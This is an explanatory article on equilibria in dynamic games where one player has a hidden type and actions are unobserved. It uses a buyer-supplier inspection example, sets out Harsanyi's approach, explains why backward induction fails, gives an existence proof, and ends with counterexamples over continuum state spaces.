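# Equilibria of dynamic games with a hidden type and unobserved actions: existence, computation and substitutes

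## What kind of game is this, and what would count as solving it?

A dynamic game is a mathematical model in which people or organisations make decisions over many stages, and each one's result depends on what the others do. In a dynamic game with a hidden type and unobserved actions, one player knows a lasting fact about the situation that the other does not, neither sees what the other does, and each receives only noisy evidence. *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2023) lists cybersecurity, transport, energy markets and industrial organisation as fields where such games arise.

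In 1953, Lloyd Shapley defined stochastic games, in which the state changes as the players act. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call them the first general dynamic model of a game. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began the study of repeated games between differently informed players in 1966, and John Harsanyi introduced games whose players do not know one another's characteristics in 1967–68.

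### A buyer and a supplier

Suppose a company buys one batch of parts every month from the same supplier, at a price of 10. The supplier is either reliable or unreliable, depending on the state of its machines. It knows which, the buyer does not, and the machines never change. This fixed fact is the supplier's type. Each month the supplier also chooses between working hard, which costs it 1, and coasting. The chance of a faulty batch depends on both:

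| Supplier's type | Works hard | Coasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 10% | 40% |
| Unreliable | 40% | 70% |

When the batch is delivered, the buyer decides whether to inspect it, at a cost of 2.5. If an inspection finds a fault, the buyer claims back the whole price. Without an inspection report the buyer has no claim, although it still discovers any fault later, when the parts go into use. A sound batch is worth 16 to the buyer and a faulty one is worth nothing.

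At the end of the month the buyer knows whether the batch was sound. That is weak evidence about the supplier, since a reliable supplier that coasts and an unreliable one that works hard have the same 40% failure rate. The supplier learns only whether a claim has arrived. A claim proves that the buyer inspected, but if no claim arrives, either the buyer did not inspect or the batch was sound.

If the buyer and supplier deal for only one month, the game can be solved by hand. Suppose the buyer believes the supplier is reliable with probability 0.6. Hard work cuts the risk of a fault by 30 points for either type, which saves the supplier 3 if an inspection is certain, so the supplier prefers to work hard when the chance of inspection is above one third. The buyer prefers to inspect when the overall risk of a fault is above 25%. If both types worked hard, that risk would be 22% and the buyer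 would not inspect. Both types would then coast, the risk would rise to 52%, and the buyer would inspect. In equilibrium, the buyer therefore inspects with probability exactly one third, and the supplier coasts just often enough to bring the risk to exactly 25%. Many combinations of coasting by the two types achieve this. For example, the reliable type may coast one time in six and the unreliable type never, or the unreliable type may coast one time in four and the reliable type never.

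If the buyer initially puts less than one half on the supplier being reliable, the risk exceeds 25% even when both types work hard, so the buyer always inspects and both types always work. A reliable supplier then earns 8 instead of about 8.67, purely because the buyer started with a lower opinion of it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyzes a market-entry game where initial beliefs also matter. The incumbent accommodates a newcomer of unknown strength when strong newcomers are common, and fights when their share falls below one third.

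### The general model

Gensbittel, Oliu-Barton and Venel (2013), in *Existence of the uniform value in repeated games*, set out a general form for two players, and it needs only a second payoff function to cover games like this one. It has the following parts:

- a finite set of states $K$, where the state is the current condition of the game;
- finite sets of actions, $I$ for player 1 and $J$ for player 2;
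- finite sets of signals, $C$ for player 1 and $D$ for player 2;
- a prior $\pi$, the probability distribution of the first state and the first pair of signals;
- a transition rule $q$, which gives the probabilities of the next state and the next signals for every current state and pair of actions;
- stage payoffs $g^1(k,i,j)$ and $g^2(k,i,j)$ for the two players.

Chance first draws $(k_1, c_1, d_1)$ from $\pi$. Player 1 sees $c_1$ and player 2 sees $d_1$. They choose actions $i_1$ and $j_1$ at the same time and receive their stage payoffs. Chance then draws $(k_2, c_2, d_2)$ from $q(k_1, i_1, j_1)$, and the second stage goes the same way. A type is a state that $q$ never changes.

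In the example, the supplier is player 1 and its opening signal is its own type, while the buyer's opening signal is blank. If a reliable supplier works hard and the buyer inspects, then with probability 0.9 the supplier sees no claim and the buyer sees a sound batch, and with probability 0.1 the supplier sees a claim and the buyer sees a fault. The expected stage payoffs are 8 for the supplier and 2.9 for the buyer. Neither can work out its own payoff, because the buyer does not know the supplier's type and the supplier does not know whether the buyer inspected. Gensbittel and colleagues likewise assume that players do not observe stage payoffs and cannot, in general, deduce them from their signals.

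The monitoring is the rule that turns states and actions into signals. It is perfect if players see each other's actions, imperfect if they do not, and private if their signals differ, as the buyer's and the supplier's do. Game theorists call the whole game a repeated game with signals, and *On values of repeated games with signals* (2014) credits its general form to Mertens, Sorin and Zamir. Computer scientists usually call it a partially observable stochastic game.

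### Incomplete, imperfect, asymmetric

People often confuse three terms that this literature uses to describe information. Information is incomplete when a player does not know the rules of the game, including the other side's payoffs or abilities. It is imperfect when a player does not see all the moves. It is asymmetric when the players know different things. Poker has complete information, since everyone knows the rules, but imperfect and asymmetric information, since each player sees only their own cards. If neither the buyer nor the supplier knew how good the machines were, their information would be incomplete but symmetric on that point.

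The buyer-supplier game has all three features, and both players have private information. The supplier knows its type and its effort. The buyer, the so-called uninformed player, builds up private information over the months because it knows when it inspected and, in months without a claim, whether the batch was sound.

Incomplete information long seemed the hardest of the three. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), Harsanyi describes two competing firms, neither of which knows the other's costs. The price one firm charges depends on what it believes about its rival's costs, what it thinks the rival believes about the first firm's costs, what it thinks the rival thinks it believes, and so on without end. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the theory's slow progress.

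His remedy was to add a move by chance at the start. Chance draws every player's type from a probability distribution that all the players know, and each player learns only their own type. The buyer's uncertainty about which game it is in becomes uncertainty about an earlier move. In Harsanyi's terms, a game of incomplete information becomes one of complete but imperfect information, and ordinary game theory applies to it. The same method also handles uncertainty about which strategies a player has, as well as about costs and payoffs. The model can give a strategy to every type and attach a ruinous payoff to its use by the types that actually lack it.

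This requires a shared distribution. In the example, both companies must know that the figure is 0.6, so the supplier must know the buyer's opinion of suppliers in general. Harsanyi called beliefs consistent when they could all come from one such distribution, and treated inconsistent beliefs separately.

### Strategies and beliefs

A player's private history at a given stage is the list of their own past actions and signals. A strategy assigns a probability to each available action after every possible private history. The buyer's strategy can depend on past inspections and faults but not on the supplier's effort, which the buyer never sees.

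This definition assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they did or saw. With perfect recall, it makes no difference whether a player draws a complete plan at random before play begins or randomises afresh at each stage, a result that Garrido-Merchán traces to Kuhn in 1953. The equivalence fails when players forget. For example, a buyer might want to inspect in both of two months with probability one half and in neither month otherwise. A buyer who remembers the first month can toss a coin once and repeat the choice, but one who forgets must toss again and will sometimes inspect in only one month.

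Players revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which weights each type by how likely it made the observed signal. Suppose, in the one-month equilibrium where only the reliable type ever coasts, the buyer finds a fault. The reliable type produces faults 15% of the time and the unreliable type 40%, so the probability that the supplier is reliable falls from 0.6 to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.15}{0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.40} = 0.36.$$

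The calculation uses the supplier's strategy as an input. In the equilibrium where only the unreliable type coasts, the same fault lowers the belief to 0.24.

### Adding up the payoffs

Over many stages the players need a way to value a stream of payoffs. Two formulas are standard. Write $g_m$ for a player's payoff at stage $m$. In the $n$-stage game each player cares about the expected average over $n$ stages,

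$$\gamma_n = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n]}{n},$$

and in the discounted game about a sum with geometrically shrinking weights,

$$\gamma_\lambda = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[g_1 + (1-\lambda)\,g_2 + (1-\lambda)^2 g_3 + \dots\right],$$

where the discount rate $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and a small $\lambda$ means a patient player. (Many authors write the formula with the discount factor $1-\lambda$ instead.) With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first month has weight 0.1 and the thirteenth about 0.028. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the whole first year accounts for only 11% of the total. One can also read $\lambda$ as the chance that the relationship ends after each stage. Shapley's own games were of this kind, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Stochastic game*: at every step there was some chance that play would stop.

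Both formulas are weighted averages of the stage payoffs, with weights that never rise from one stage to the next. Neyman (2026) points out in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* that every such average is itself a weighted average of $n$-stage averages. The discounted payoff puts weight $n\lambda^2(1-\lambda)^{n-1}$ on the $n$-stage average, so when $\lambda$ is small, nearly all the weight falls on long games. This is part of the appeal of a uniform equilibrium, in which the same strategies work in every sufficiently long game.

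### What a solution is

A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player and type, from which no player of any type gains by deviating alone. In symbols, $\sigma^*$ is an equilibrium if

$$\gamma^i(\sigma^{*i}, \sigma^{*-i}) \ge \gamma^i(\tau^i, \sigma^{*-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\tau^i$, where $-i$ stands for the other player. It does no harm to compute the payoffs before chance draws the types. As long as every type has positive probability, a deviation that helped one type would also raise the average. An epsilon-equilibrium is the approximate version, in which a deviation may gain a player at most a small amount $\varepsilon$.

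In games with several stages, a Bayes-Nash equilibrium can rest on empty threats. Suppose the supplier's strategy is to coast for ever once it receives a claim. If this deters the buyer from inspecting, no claim ever arrives, so the definition does not require coasting to be the supplier's best reply to one. Bayes' rule cannot determine beliefs after a claim either, because a claim has probability zero. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out empty threats by requiring strategies to be best replies after every history, including those that should never occur, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Noise also removes part of the problem. Faulty batches happen whatever the supplier does, so even a Bayes-Nash equilibrium restricts how the buyer responds to the first one.

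How much an equilibrium settles depends on whether the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. A zero-sum game of this kind, discounted or $n$-stage, has a value $v$, the payoff that player 1 can secure against any opponent and that player 2 can hold player 1 to:

$$v = \sup_\sigma \inf_\tau \gamma(\sigma,\tau) = \inf_\tau \sup_\sigma \gamma(\sigma,\tau).$$

In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same payoff, and if each player takes a strategy from a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium. Ouyang and colleagues stress that neither property extends to general-sum games, where the players' interests partly coincide. The buyer-supplier game is general-sum because inspections and faulty batches both destroy money that the two could have shared. Such a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and a player who finds one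 still doesn't know which one the other player has in mind.

Even then, "solving the game" can mean three things: showing that an equilibrium exists, describing one briefly enough for somebody to follow it, or computing one in a reasonable time. After twelve months the supplier may have been through any of $4^{12}$, or 16,777,216, sequences of its own effort and claims, so each type's strategy for the thirteenth month alone is a list of nearly 17 million probabilities, unless some short summary of the past will do instead. A proof that an equilibrium exists may also give no hint of how to compute it. In the one-month game all three tasks are easy: the circle of best replies leads to an equilibrium, three probabilities describe it, and a little arithmetic finds them. Over many months, an equilibrium may exist without being easy to describe or compute. Ouyang and colleagues look for equilibria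 that rest on a compressed version of each player's information and can be computed stage by stage, working backwards from the end, but they warn that a game may have no such equilibrium.

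## Why do a hidden type and unseen actions break the usual methods?

When all players can see the state, they can split a long game into a series of short ones. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, trace this approach to Shapley's 1953 proof that every zero-sum stochastic game has a discounted value. If $v(k)$ is the value of the game starting from state $k$, then

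$$v(k) = \operatorname{val}\left[\lambda\, g(k,i,j) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k'} q(k' \mid k,i,j)\, v(k')\right].$$

The brackets contain player 1's payoff in a one-stage game, the sum of today's payoff with weight $\lambda$ and the average value of the next state with weight $1-\lambda$. The symbol val stands for the value of that game.

For example, suppose a game is either open or closed. Once it closes, player 1 gets nothing more. While it is open, each player picks 1 or 2, and player 1 earns 1 if the choices match. If both pick 2, the game then closes. With $\lambda = 1/2$ and $v$ for the value of the open game, player 1's payoff in the small game is $\frac12 + \frac12 v$ if both pick 1, $\frac12$ if both pick 2, and $\frac12 v$ if they differ. Solving it gives $v^2 - 3v + 1 = 0$, so $v \approx 0.382$, and each player picks 1 with probability 0.382. Solving the small game repeatedly from the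 guess $v = 0$ also approaches this value. It gives 0.25, 0.339, 0.369, 0.378 and so on, and each round at least halves the error.

Arlington Fink extended the existence result to general-sum games with many players, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each player's action depends only on the current state. If the number of stages is fixed, backward induction finds one by solving the last stage for every state, entering the resulting payoffs into the stage before, and repeating. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012) point out in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* that this replaces a search through a very large space of strategies with a series of one-stage games.

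The method works because the current state contains everything about the past that matters and all players know that state. A hidden type and unseen actions undermine both conditions.

### Beliefs depend on strategies

The standard method for a single decision-maker who cannot see the state is to treat the belief about the state as if it were the state. The decision-maker updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each signal and can plan backwards from the end as before. In a game, however, a player's belief also depends on the other player's strategy, as the buyer's did after a faulty batch.

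Suppose the informed player is of type H or type L with probability 1/2 each, and can play $a$ or $b$. Type H always plays $a$. The uninformed player thinks that type L plays $a$ half the time, and receives a signal that matches the action with probability 0.8. Type H then produces signal $a$ with probability 0.8, and type L with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. After signal $a$, the belief in H is

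$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.615,$$

and after signal $b$ it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.286.$$

If the uninformed player thinks that type L always plays $a$, both types produce the same signals and the belief stays at 0.5. If the uninformed player thinks that type L always plays $b$, signal $a$ raises the belief to 0.8. The same signal can lead to three different beliefs. Type L can also depart from the expected strategy without being noticed, and the uninformed player will then keep updating the belief with the wrong formula.

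Nayyar and colleagues call this dependence the essential impediment to backward induction. In their notation, the belief that both players can compute from shared information changes according to

$$\pi_{t+1} = F_t(\pi_t, \gamma^1_t, \gamma^2_t, z_{t+1}),$$

where $z_{t+1}$ is the new shared information and $\gamma^i_t$ is the rule by which player $i$ turns private information into an action. In some games the two rules drop out of the formula, and backward induction works again. One such case is a game where the players tell each other all their observations and actions one stage late. With a longer delay, the property fails. A type that the informed player acts on but never discloses is an extreme case, because the uninformed player can learn about it only by interpreting behaviour.

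### Beliefs about beliefs

So far it has not mattered whether the informed player sees the signal. If only the uninformed player sees it, the informed player no longer knows what the uninformed player believes, and the informed player's own past action becomes private information about that belief. In the example, an informed player who has played $a$ puts probability 0.8 on the belief being 0.615 and 0.2 on its being 0.286. These probabilities are reversed for one who has played $b$.

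The uninformed player now also has to estimate what the informed player knows about the uninformed player's belief. After signal $a$, there is a 0.923 probability that the informed player really played $a$ and so expects the belief to be high, and a 0.077 probability that the informed player expects it to be low. If the informed player also receives private signals about what the uninformed player does next, those signals are evidence about the uninformed player's belief, and the uninformed player must guess what they were. The economist Robert Townsend described this problem in 1983 as forecasting the forecasts of others.

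Harsanyi's move by chance gives the players a common prior, and once the strategies are fixed, Bayes' rule determines every belief at every level. These beliefs are still hard to work with because they grow more complex at each level. The uninformed player's belief about the type is a single number, the informed player's belief about that belief is a probability distribution over numbers, and the next level is a distribution over such distributions. Every new signal can change all of them.

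The players also cannot agree to stop at some level. Suppose both base their actions only on beliefs up to level $n$. To predict what the other will do, each needs a belief about the other's level-$n$ belief, which is a belief of level $n+1$. The best reply therefore generally uses one more level than the strategy it responds to, so no finite number of levels is guaranteed to be enough.

The hierarchy of beliefs does close if the higher levels can be worked out from the lower ones. *Signaling with Private Monitoring* (Cisternas and Kolb, 2021) shows this for a class of games with a normally distributed type, quadratic payoffs, Gaussian noise and linear strategies. The uninformed player privately sees a noisy signal of the informed player's action, and the uninformed player's own actions produce a public signal. In equilibrium, the informed player's belief about the other's belief is a weighted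 average of the type and the belief an outsider would form from the public signal alone. Forecasting this second-order belief therefore only requires forecasting the type, so the players need no further levels. The existence proof covers horizons up to a limit, which is shorter when the initial uncertainty about the type is greater.

Good equilibria can exist even when the hierarchy of beliefs is endless. *Common Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Yamamoto, 2019) studies players who learn an unknown state from private signals. For almost all signal distributions, the paper constructs equilibria in which the state becomes common knowledge in the long run. The players' strategies are optimal whichever state is true, so they do not need to track the hierarchy.

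### Actions do two jobs

An action in these games both earns a payoff and changes what the other player believes. Vasal (2018), in *Sequential decomposition of dynamic games with asymmetric information and dependent states*, compares this with a single decision-maker, whose actions either exploit what is known or explore to learn more. In a game, actions can also reveal the player's private information to others.

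Suppose the earlier example has a second stage in which the uninformed player decides whether to trust the informed player. Trusting is worthwhile only if the uninformed player's belief in H is at least 0.6. Type L earns 1 more in the first stage by playing $b$ than by playing $a$, but gains 4 in the second stage if trusted. Type H prefers $a$ in any case.

If only the first stage counted, type L would play $b$. The uninformed player would then assign probability 0.8 to type H after signal $a$, and would trust. Playing $a$ instead would raise the chance of that signal from 0.2 to 0.8. This would gain type L $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$ in expectation, more than the 1 it would lose by playing $a$. But if type L always played $a$, the signal would carry no information about the type, the belief would stay at 0.5, and the uninformed player would never trust, so type L would have no reason to play $a$.

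In equilibrium, type L plays $a$ with probability 5/9, which brings the belief after signal $a$ to 0.6. At this belief the uninformed player is indifferent, and trusts with probability 5/12. The expected gain from playing $a$ is then $2.4 \times 5/12 = 1$, so type L is indifferent too.

Backward induction would solve the second stage first, choosing an action for every possible belief: trust above 0.6, don't trust below it, and either one at 0.6 itself. Suppose it chose "trust" at 0.6. If type L played $a$ with probability 5/9 or less, signal $a$ would lead to trust, and type L would want to play $a$ always. If type L played $a$ more often, signal $a$ would not lead to trust, and type L would want to play $b$ always. So no first-stage strategy is consistent with "trust" at 0.6, and "don't trust" fails in the same way. Only trusting with probability 5/12 works at 0.6, and that number depends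 on type L's first-stage cost, so the second stage cannot be solved before the first.

In Shapley's equation, the entries in the small game are fixed once the values of the next states are known. Here, type L's payoff from $a$ depends on how the uninformed player interprets signal $a$, and that interpretation depends on the strategy that the small game is supposed to determine. Vasal describes the result as a joint fixed-point problem, in which one must find strategies and beliefs that are consistent with each other for all players and all histories at once. The computation this takes grows double exponentially with the number of stages. The same circularity arises even in the well-behaved class that Cisternas and Kolb study, where the equations for learning run forward from the prior and the equations for behaviour run backward from the end of the game.

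The two jobs can also conflict, which changes the outcome of the game. In one of Cisternas and Kolb's applications, a leader tries to convey the state of the world to a follower while keeping their actions coordinated. Leaders who know that the state is high take higher actions, expect their followers to have noticed, and therefore raise their actions further. The follower can learn more than if the leader knew the follower's belief, yet the team performs worse. In another application, a politician with a hidden bias wants to appear unbiased. Strongly biased politicians expect to have made a worse impression, so they correct their behaviour more. This reveals less about their bias, so a politician can be better off not knowing exactly how others see them.

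### No common starting point for the rest of the game

Unseen actions cause trouble even when there is no hidden type. The standard example is secret price-cutting. Firms negotiate prices privately with industrial buyers, so a firm whose sales fall may not know whether a rival is undercutting it or it is having a bad month. *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence* (Yamamoto, 2012) traces the example to George Stigler in 1964 and cites the markets for lysine and vitamins as recent cases.

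If everyone sees the same signals, the players can base their future actions on the public record alone. After any record, they all know what each is supposed to do next, and the rest of the game is again a game with a commonly known start. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti used this recursive structure in 1990 to compute equilibrium payoffs by working only with today's actions and promised future payoffs.

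When players see only private signals, they have no shared record of past play. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) attributes the complexity of these games to this lack of common information. Suppose two business partners each see only their own results and follow the rule "cooperate until you have a bad month, then stop cooperating for ever". Even if both cooperate, each has a 10% chance of a bad month, independently of the other. If one partner has a bad first month, Bayes' rule implies that it was bad luck, because the rule told the other to cooperate that month. The other partner has probably had a good month and will go on cooperating, so a partner who values the relationship may prefer to ignore the bad result. But if both partners ignore bad months, neither loses anything by cheating.

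According to *Private Monitoring with Infinite Histories* (Phelan and Skrzypacz, 2006), play after the first stage of an equilibrium is generally a correlated equilibrium rather than an equilibrium of the original kind. In a correlated equilibrium, each player acts on a private cue, and the cues are statistically related. Here the cues are the players' private histories, which grow more complicated at every stage. The game after ten stages therefore differs from the game after five, even if the payoffs and the signal rule have not changed.

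*Recursive structure and equilibria in games with private monitoring* shows that the game can still be written recursively, as a sequence of one-stage games with incomplete information. However, each player's private information in those games has to include whatever they remember that affects play, so the rewriting does not by itself provide a short summary of the history.

One way to get a short summary is to restrict the strategies. Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, consider strategies that run on a finite automaton, a rule with a fixed number of internal modes such as "cooperating" and "punishing". A player then only needs the probability that the opponent is in each mode, and the number of these probabilities stays fixed as the game goes on. The probabilities can still differ after each of infinitely many histories, but the gain from deviating is linear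 in them, so it is enough to check the most extreme beliefs that can arise. Applying this to secret price-setting, they found that one-period price wars withstand private monitoring better than two-period ones.

Michihiro Kandori and Ichiro Obara developed a related method. If the opponent's automaton is fixed, the player faces a decision problem with a hidden state and no other strategic player. *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, by Joe, Iwasaki and colleagues, uses the theory of such problems to test whether given automata are best replies to each other.

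When strategies keep only a finite summary of the past, long-term incentives can disappear. Pęski (2012), in *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*, proved this for a class of games with infinitely many possible signals. In these games, no division of the signals into two groups separates clearly different beliefs about the opponent, and small random shocks affect each player's payoffs. The shocks make the probability of each action vary continuously with the player's beliefs, but a finite summary allows only finitely many such probabilities at each stage. A quantity that varies continuously over a connected set but takes only finitely many values must be constant, so the past has no effect on play. Play at every stage is then an equilibrium of the one-stage game. If any one of the three assumptions (connected signals, payoff shocks and finite summaries) is dropped,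 some games do have other equilibria.

According to *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2008), no full description of the equilibria of games with private monitoring existed at the time. Much of the progress until then had come from belief-free play, where each player's strategy is optimal whatever the other has seen.

The table shows which difficulties arise in each case, assuming that players who do not see actions receive private signals instead.

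| | No hidden type | One player's type is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions seen** | Everyone shares the same history, and backward induction works | The history is still shared, but beliefs depend on strategies and actions do two jobs |
| **Actions unseen** | Each player must infer what the other has seen, and the recursive structure is lost | All the difficulties arise together, including beliefs about beliefs about the type |

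When a type is hidden, it matters a great deal whether the players see each other's actions. If the uninformed player learns about the type only from actions that both players see, the informed player can use the equilibrium strategies to work out exactly what the other believes. Both players then know this belief, so it can partly replace the visible state. If the actions are unseen and the signals private, the players need some other shared information for this.

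## When is an equilibrium known to exist?

If there are finitely many types, states, actions and signals, and the players discount the future, the game always has a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. This is true however uninformative the signals are, even if neither player ever observes anything. Hidden types, unobserved actions and infinite hierarchies of beliefs do make equilibria hard to find.

Papers often state only the version of this result that they need. *A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games* (2015) notes that finite zero-sum games with private signals have a value, both with discounting and over $n$ stages. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) shows that equilibria exist in discounted general-sum games where no player sees the state and all players see the same signals. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite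 Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) proves a theorem that covers games with both private signals and general-sum payoffs, including many infinite games. For finite games there is a proof short enough to give here.

### The proof

We can rescale each player's payoffs so that every stage payoff lies between 0 and 1 without changing anyone's preferences. We then cut the game at stage $T$ by setting all later payoffs to zero. Each player now has finitely many private histories that matter, and therefore finitely many complete plans of action. The random draw of a type is one more chance move, so the expected payoffs from each pair of plans form an ordinary, though very large, payoff table.

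Nash's theorem implies that every such table has an equilibrium if the players may choose their plans at random. Because the players have perfect recall, they can instead randomise afresh after each private history, by Kuhn's result. Let $\sigma_T$ denote the resulting strategies, with arbitrary play after stage $T$.

The stages after $T$ have a total weight of $(1-\lambda)^T$ in the original game. Restoring their payoffs therefore raises a player's total by at most that amount and never lowers it. Write $\bar\gamma^i$ for player $i$'s payoff in the cut game and $\gamma^i$ for the payoff in the original one. If player $i$ deviates to any other strategy $\tau$, then

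$$\gamma^i(\tau,\sigma_T^{-i}) \le \bar\gamma^i(\tau,\sigma_T^{-i}) + (1-\lambda)^T \le \bar\gamma^i(\sigma_T) + (1-\lambda)^T \le \gamma^i(\sigma_T) + (1-\lambda)^T.$$

So $\sigma_T$ is an epsilon-equilibrium of the whole game, with $\varepsilon = (1-\lambda)^T$.

Next, let $T$ grow. A strategy is an infinite list of probabilities, one for each private history and action, which we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has a convergent subsequence, so we can select values of $T$ along which the first probability converges, then, among these, values along which the second converges too, and so on. Every probability converges along the sequence whose $n$th term is the $n$th value in the $n$th selection. Let $\sigma^*$ be the limit.

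The last step is to check that $\sigma^*$ is an equilibrium. Payoffs in the first $M$ stages depend on finitely many probabilities, and all later stages together are worth at most $(1-\lambda)^M$, which is tiny when $M$ is large. Payoffs therefore vary continuously with the strategies. Both ends of the inequality above converge, the term $(1-\lambda)^T$ vanishes, and what remains is

$$\gamma^i(\tau,\sigma^{*-i}) \le \gamma^i(\sigma^*)$$

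for every $\tau$, so no deviation pays.

This argument does not use beliefs, so it avoids the circularity that makes backward induction fail. Nash's theorem gives complete strategies that are best replies to each other, and the beliefs then follow from Bayes' rule.

### Removing empty threats

The equilibrium above may still rest on threats that nobody would carry out. To exclude these, one can require every player to choose every action with at least some tiny probability after every history. Every possible history then has a positive probability, Bayes' rule determines all beliefs, and the same proof gives an equilibrium of the constrained game. The next step is to take limits of both the strategies and the beliefs as this minimum probability goes to zero. Convergent subsequences exist as before, because a belief is a probability distribution over the finitely many ways the game may have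 gone so far.

The limit is a sequential equilibrium, a concept David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. It is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium with an extra condition. After an event that should never happen, players' beliefs must be the limit of the beliefs that rare mistakes would produce. For example, a supplier who expects no inspections and then receives a claim must conclude that the buyer inspected by mistake and reply sensibly.

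*Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008, reprinted from 1983) showed in general that the subgame-perfect equilibria of an infinite game are limits of approximate equilibria of ever longer truncated versions of it, and extended the result to sequential equilibrium. Greinecker and colleagues use forced mistakes, but make later ones much rarer than earlier ones. Once a player has reached a given point, the chance of being forced to make a mistake later is then at most $1/n$, where $n$ can be arbitrarily large.

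### The size of the strategies

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the players tolerate an error of 0.01, or 1% of the gap between a player's best and worst stage payoffs. In the buyer-supplier game, this error is about 0.07 a month for the supplier and 0.10 for the buyer. Since $0.9^{43} \approx 0.0108$ and $0.9^{44} \approx 0.0097$, solving the game cut at $T = 44$ is enough.

With two actions and two signals, a player has $4^{44}$, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$, possible private histories after 44 months. A strategy for the cut game consists of about $10^{26}$ probabilities, and a computer writing down a billion of them a second would take more than three billion years. With a discount factor of 0.99, $T$ rises to 459 and the number of histories to about $10^{276}$.

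Some games have equilibria with much shorter descriptions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. In the games of *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, the players share a belief about the state that depends only on past actions and public signals, and there is an equilibrium in which each player's action depends only on that belief. With private signals, there may be no equilibrium that uses only shared beliefs. The step from $\sigma_T$ to $\sigma^*$ doesn't help either, because it proves that a convergent subsequence exists without showing how to find one.

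The bound also weakens as players become more patient, because $T$ goes to infinity as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The theorem therefore does not provide one pair of strategies for all patient players. Existence is much harder to establish when payoffs are long-run averages. Neyman describes it as a foundational open problem even for finite stochastic games whose state everyone can see.

### What goes wrong with a continuum

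Economic models often let a type or state, such as a cost, a price or a stock of wealth, take any value in an interval. The proof then fails at the start, because even a one-stage game has infinitely many plans, and with uncountably many types one cannot list the probabilities and make them converge one after another.

Some strategies also make no sense as random behaviour. An expected payoff is well defined only if the proportion of types playing each action is well defined. Strategies that meet this condition are called measurable. Game theorists normally count only measurable equilibria, both for this reason and because nobody can write down an explicit strategy that is not measurable.

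In 2003 Robert Simon published a one-stage game with three players, finitely many actions and no measurable equilibrium. Its states are infinite sequences, and *Locally Finite Knowledge Structures* (2011) traces the failure to shifting a sequence by one place. The same mechanism is easier to follow in the game from Levy's *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (2013). That game has no hidden information and only one player moves at a time, so the continuum of states alone causes the failure.

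The state is an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses, each $+1$ or $-1$, which all players see. The player whose turn it is chooses L or R. That either stops the game or passes it to the next player with the first toss deleted. After allowing for discounting, the payoffs to the player who moves are:

| First toss | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | Pass on; earn 1 if the next player plays L, otherwise 0 | Stop; earn 0.3 |
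| $-1$ | Stop; earn 0.7 | Pass on; earn 1 if the next player plays L, otherwise 0 |

A finite group of players takes turns, and the group is large enough for players to ignore the payoffs from their own later turns. A player who is sure of the next player's action wants to match it after $+1$ and do the opposite after $-1$. Suppose there were a stationary equilibrium, in which each action depends only on the current state.

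Players would then almost never randomise. If the next player's action is certain, the present player has a single best reply, so a player can randomise only when the next one does too. Each state can follow from two earlier ones, which differ in the deleted toss. After $+1$, the earlier player is indifferent only if the next one plays L with a probability of about 0.3, and after $-1$, only if that probability is about 0.7. The probability cannot be both, so at most one of the two earlier players randomises. If $m$ is the proportion of states in which the player randomises, then $m \le m/2$, so $m = 0$.

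In almost every state, therefore, the player picks one action for certain. Working back from a later player shows that changing any single toss before that point flips the present player's choice. Changing the first toss pairs every L state with an R state, so exactly half of all states lead to L. But swapping two tosses changes either none of the sequence or two places in it, so the choice stays the same. By the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law, an event that depends on independent, identically distributed tosses and is unaffected by such swaps has probability 0 or 1. The choice of L therefore cannot have probability one half, so the equilibrium does not exist.

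In effect, each player would have to work out whether an infinite sequence contains an even or an odd number of $-1$s, and no measurable rule can do that. The argument still holds with small errors, so there is no approximate stationary equilibrium either.

The game does have an equilibrium if the players can remember the past. The first player chooses L, and each later player matches or reverses the previous player's action, depending on the toss that has just disappeared. Each player then does what the previous player was relying on. An older theorem guarantees that every discounted game of this kind has such a history-dependent equilibrium.

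Hellman's *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria* (2012, final version 2014) turns this sequence of players into a hierarchy of beliefs in a one-stage game with two players and two actions. At a given sequence of tosses, one player's best reply depends on what the other would do at the same sequence without its first toss. That depends on what the first player would do at the sequence without its first two tosses, and so on without end. Whatever measurable strategies the players use, some type can gain at least 0.01 by deviating. Simon's game does have approximate equilibria, as Hellman learned from Simon.

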